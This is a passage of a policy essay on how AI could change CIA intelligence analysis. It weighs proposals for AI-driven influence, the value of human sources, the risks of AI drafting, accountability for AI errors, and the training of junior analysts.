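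The rumour is the kind of "subtle intervention" the article proposes for shaping adversaries' behaviour, which goes well beyond giving policymakers judgments. Charles Russo, apparently responding to the article, welcomes AI that improves sourcing and tests assumptions, but objects to using it as a reason to turn intelligence into a means of influence. There is also a practical problem, because a team that spreads a rumour and then assesses whether it worked is judging its own performance.

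The article's weakest point is its evidence. It promises policymakers a "quantifiable advantage" but doesn't quantify it, and it describes no trial. That is forgivable in a proposal for research, but the plan for AI to "synthesize new data to fill gaps" in the second phase is worrying whatever the evidence. This may only mean clearly labelled estimates. But if no satellite passed over the northern base on 3 March, a plausible guess at the number of trucks that day must not end up in the same column as the real counts.

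Amy McAuliffe, a visiting professor at the University of Notre Dame, told a University of Virginia conference that one lesson of Iraq was that analysts should acknowledge gaps in what they know, according to NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026). American agencies had wrongly concluded that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Another panellist, Rebecca Hersman of the Centre for the Governance of AI, warned that models tend to give an answer even when they don't have one.

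The paper also leaves it unclear who would be in charge. In the third phase, people make the final decisions, yet AI "autonomously detects and exploits" opportunities to influence adversaries. Both can be true if people approve a general plan and AI chooses the individual actions. But a single badly chosen rumour could then start the war the plan was meant to prevent.

### Why human sources may matter more

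Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, argues for old-fashioned spying. He is a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, and worked for the CIA from 2008 to 2014, including as a case officer in Latin America. He writes about collecting intelligence, but collection also affects analysis, because AI given only electronic material will lack what human sources could have added.

He assumes that AI doesn't wipe out or completely subjugate humanity, and that people still have access to some secrets. He then gives three reasons why human sources will become more important:

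- **Advantage.** AI will make satellite imagery and other technical collection cheap for everyone, so having it will give a country less of an edge. Mulligan compares this to betting on horses. In the 1980s, gamblers with statistical models beat the old hands, but now every serious gambler has a model and the edge increasingly comes from instinct again.
- **Noise.** A country could surround each real phone call with ten convincing fakes. A human agent might not know what was said in the real call, but could know that it took place.
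- **Communication.** Deepfakes and AI-assisted hacking will make electronic messages harder to trust. Handing over a note in person, or leaving it in a hiding place, avoids both.

The argument about noise matters most for analysts. If there are ten fake calls for every real one, a randomly chosen conversation about fuel trucks has a one in eleven chance of being real, and translating a fake more accurately doesn't help. An agent would know about only a few of the calls, so most of the uncertainty would remain.

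Mulligan considers his three arguments largely independent, so one could fail without damaging the others. But all three require officers to be in contact with agents, and he also says AI-controlled cameras and tiny drones could make that contact far more dangerous. If he is right about the drones, human reporting could become scarcer as it becomes more valuable. He points out that a scarce source can still be decisive, but the CIA couldn't count on having one in this particular army.

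He is open to using AI to judge people. He cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to do worse in the field. He also suggests that an AI officer handle first contact with walk-ins, strangers who turn up offering secrets. If 5 of 100 walk-ins were genuine and the rest were lying, a system with 98 per cent accuracy would accept about 5 genuine walk-ins and 2 liars. At 80 per cent, it would accept 4 genuine ones and 19 liars, and turn away one real source. Officers now take the risk of meeting walk-ins themselves because they fear turning away a real source.

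### Delegating twice

The counterintelligence analyst Martin argues that policymakers delegate intelligence work because they can't do it themselves. If so, an analyst who gives the interpretation to AI is delegating a second time, perhaps without the policymaker's knowledge. This isn't necessarily wrong, since an analyst who doesn't know Arabic already depends on a translator. But the analyst can ask the translator about an odd phrase, and the translator's employer has tested their Arabic. The idea of delegation alone doesn't settle how much an analyst may pass on to a machine, or what the analyst must know about the machine first.

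Martin's premise is also becoming less true for part of the work. Officials still can't hide a microphone in a foreign base, but they can give a chatbot forty newspaper articles and ask what the articles mean. Hersman said that officials frustrated by the secrecy about sources may turn to their own language models for advice. They will still need the CIA for anything that depends on secrets, such as the recording of the two supply officers, which the chatbot won't have.

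In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, sees the pressure from customers as a reason to move quickly. He argues that without radical change, the intelligence agencies risk becoming obsolete before they notice. According to SCSP, David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, told the April summit that AI was fundamentally changing how analysts combine different kinds of intelligence, and that agencies needed a new workforce skilled in using it. Neither man specifies in these statements which judgments should remain with people.

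Wayne McCool, formerly the CIA's associate deputy director for analysis, would keep unrefined AI output away from policymakers. He said at the Virginia conference that AI can't make judgments about values and should have no part in choosing targets or deciding whether force is justified.

Bruce Frost, the other retired CIA executive on both panels, stressed that AI helps agencies deliver credible assessments faster. He also said that building a model for intelligence work from scratch is usually better than adapting a commercial one. His employer, Rhombus Power, sells AI to intelligence agencies, so it benefits if they take his advice. McCool doesn't seem to work for a supplier. The CIA has not always followed Frost's advice, since OSIRIS ran on several companies' models. Frost may be right about narrow jobs such as detecting missile launches, but an agency that builds its own language model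 has to keep up with companies that release better ones every few months.

### Can a machine draft without thinking?

Ellis's promise that AI co-workers won't do the analysts' thinking is hardest to keep when an analyst is still undecided, because it's easier to accept a reasonable suggestion in the AI's draft than to think of a different one.

Writing also helps people find mistakes in their own thinking. An analyst who has to finish the sentence "This is an exercise because..." may notice that the fuel trucks would be just as useful in an attack. A program can finish the sentence smoothly without anyone noticing the problem. Brown (2024) worried in *The Incalculable Element* that AI could become a crutch for analysts' thinking.

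Mulligan gives another reason for caution, although he is writing about messages that AI tailors to a particular person. Such a message convinces partly through evidence and partly through pure persuasion, and the recipient can't tell them apart. The more skilful the persuasion, the less the message should change the recipient's mind. An AI draft raises a similar problem even when nobody intends to manipulate the analyst. Clumsy writing used to be a sign that the author hadn't worked out the argument, but a language model writes clearly whether the argument is good or bad.

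But analysts have never written entirely alone. They start from last month's paper, colleagues suggest sentences and managers rewrite them, and nobody believes this stops analysts from thinking. AI could make them think harder by drafting the best case for the opposite conclusion, a step people tend to skip when they have a deadline. McCool also expects AI to help analysts with their confidence levels, if experts fit it into the work properly.

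But an analyst can ask a colleague where a suggested sentence came from. McAuliffe said that no AI system in government or industry can yet explain its reasoning, and Meyerriecks had the same worry in 2017. Today's models will readily list reasons for a conclusion, but it's hard to know whether those reasons produced it. That may matter less than it seems, because people are also often wrong about why they believe things, and an analyst can check the stated reasons against the documents whether a person or a model wrote those reasons. However, this check won't uncover evidence that the model ignored.

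The CIA could separate drafting from thinking by having analysts write down a conclusion, its likelihood and their main reasons before they see an AI draft. This might take ten minutes. The step wouldn't be enough if an AI agent had also chosen the evidence, because the analysts' views would then depend on the agent's selection.

The CIA could fairly easily test whether it matters when analysts see an AI draft. It could give analysts old cases with known outcomes, show half of them a flawed AI draft at the start, and show the others the same draft only after they had written down their own view. If the first group repeated many more of the draft's mistakes, the CIA would know that the order matters. Existing experiments on AI drafting don't answer this question, and even experienced officers' opinions can't replace a test.

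### Who answers for a machine's mistake?

Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's chief AI officer, asked at an Amazon summit in Washington who was "taking on the risk" when people and AI work together. She answered that people must keep the critical decisions and risk assessments, according to GovCIO Media's *CIA’s Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*. Martin likewise says that collecting and interpreting information is the responsibility of intelligence officers.

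A rule that whoever approves a paper answers for it would be simple, but it could punish officers for errors in material they could not have fully read. Suppose an officer has three AI agents search 4,000 intercepts, and one of them omits two reports of field hospitals near the border. The officer approves the sentence "An attack this spring is unlikely", and the army attacks. The CIA used the agents because the officer could not have read all 4,000 intercepts. Punishing the officer wouldn't enable the next one to read them all, and it may teach everyone to avoid the tool or to add "we cannot rule out an attack" to every paper.

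Grunspan and colleagues propose teams that could act without asking superiors, which would make blame even harder to assign. They argue that this lets teams respond quickly. Speed matters when a source is in danger and needs help within the hour, but much less when an analyst has days to finish a paper.

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that analysts lacked the time to record which hypotheses they considered and how they weighed each source's biases, and that AI makes such records practical. The main product would then be a searchable log of the analysis instead of a finished paper. If an AI agent overlooked two reports on field hospitals before an attack, investigators could use the log to learn whether the agent had misread them or an officer had told it to ignore medical units.

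A log is more useful for explaining a mistake than for preventing one, because an officer who doesn't have time to read 4,000 intercepts won't have time to read 4,000 notes about them. Analysts who expect auditors to read the log may also stop recording their more unusual ideas, some of which will be right.

The CIA could also divide the responsibility, as Operations and the analysts already do with raw reports. The office that approves an AI filter could answer for how often it misses important messages, and the analyst could answer for the instructions, the conclusion and having read the main sources. If the office had knowingly accepted a filter that misses 5 per cent of important messages, it would have to defend that choice, even if nobody had been careless when it missed one.

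If something goes wrong, the analyst could blame the filter, the office could blame the supplier, and the supplier could blame the analyst's instructions. To avoid this, the CIA would have to decide in advance who is responsible for what. McCool's rule about unrefined output would limit the damage, because a mistake in an experiment is much less serious if it never reaches a policymaker.

### How junior analysts become experts

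Ellis hopes AI will free officers from routine work so they have time for critical thinking and mentoring. MeriTalk reported that at the cybersecurity conference in September 2026 he described the staff he wants in five years as "an elite workforce" and "a minimal workforce", with more technical background than today's staff. A degree in science or engineering would help applicants but wouldn't be essential.

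Ellis also said AI can help analysts find patterns and connections in large amounts of intelligence, according to Otto (2026), in *CIA’s Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates*. Otto adds that AI can cut tasks from hundreds of hours to hours. MeriTalk quotes what seems to be the same remark, but there Ellis was talking about cyberattacks, so it shouldn't be taken as an estimate of the time analysts save.

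Removing routine work is a problem because people learn from it. Someone who has read two years of dull messages between supply officers knows that fuel goes north every March and will notice when shells go with it, which an analyst who has read only summaries may miss. Mulligan's advice to case officers also depends on such experience. He warns that if they let AI plan their routes to secret meetings, a rival service with similar software could predict the routes, so he wants officers to add their own idiosyncratic judgment. It's hard to see how they would acquire that judgment without planning many routes themselves.

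A smaller workforce could also mean fewer future experts. Suppose the CIA hires 100 analysts a year and 30 stay long enough to become senior. If it hires 40 a year and the same share stay, only 12 from each year's hires will become senior. Most of the people who will have to spot an AI system's subtle mistakes in 2036 are junior now or haven't joined yet.

But it isn't clear that Ellis wants fewer recruits. He said the CIA was meeting all its hiring goals for the year and taking on its largest class of Operations officers in 20 years. The reports of his speech give no figure for analysts. A "minimal" workforce could have fewer managers or support staff and just as many junior analysts.

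People also disagree about what recruits need to know. Cohen wants professionals skilled in AI, and Ellis wants more technical expertise, partly because the private sector now holds much of the information the CIA needs about China. Mulligan thinks case officers need only basic training in AI, enough to pay attention when someone mentions extreme ultraviolet lithography, a method of making advanced computer chips. He thinks headquarters can supply the deeper knowledge. His view also seems right for analysts who use AI. Knowing that language models sometimes get numbers wrong, as an engineer would, isn't enough to recognize that fifty fuel trucks is an absurd number for a particular base. That requires knowledge of the army.

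AI might also train people faster than routine work did. McCool and Frost discussed its use for training and feedback in *Is AI Actually Useful for Intelligence Analysis?*, an episode of SCSP's podcast Intel at the Edge. A junior analyst could read the evidence from an old crisis, write a judgment, get comments from an AI tutor and then learn what happened. Fifty such cases a year would provide far more feedback than ordinary work, where the outcome may take months to become clear. But somebody has usually already picked out the relevant evidence in an old case, so the exercise would do little to teach junior analysts how to find it.

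Junior analysts could learn what normal traffic looks like by checking the messages that the filters reject. Reading 500 randomly chosen ones a week, at a minute each, would take an analyst a little over eight hours, or about a fifth of the work week. It would also give the CIA the continuing checks on its filters that it needs anyway, but an agency hoping for a minimal workforce may not want to use that much of an analyst's time.
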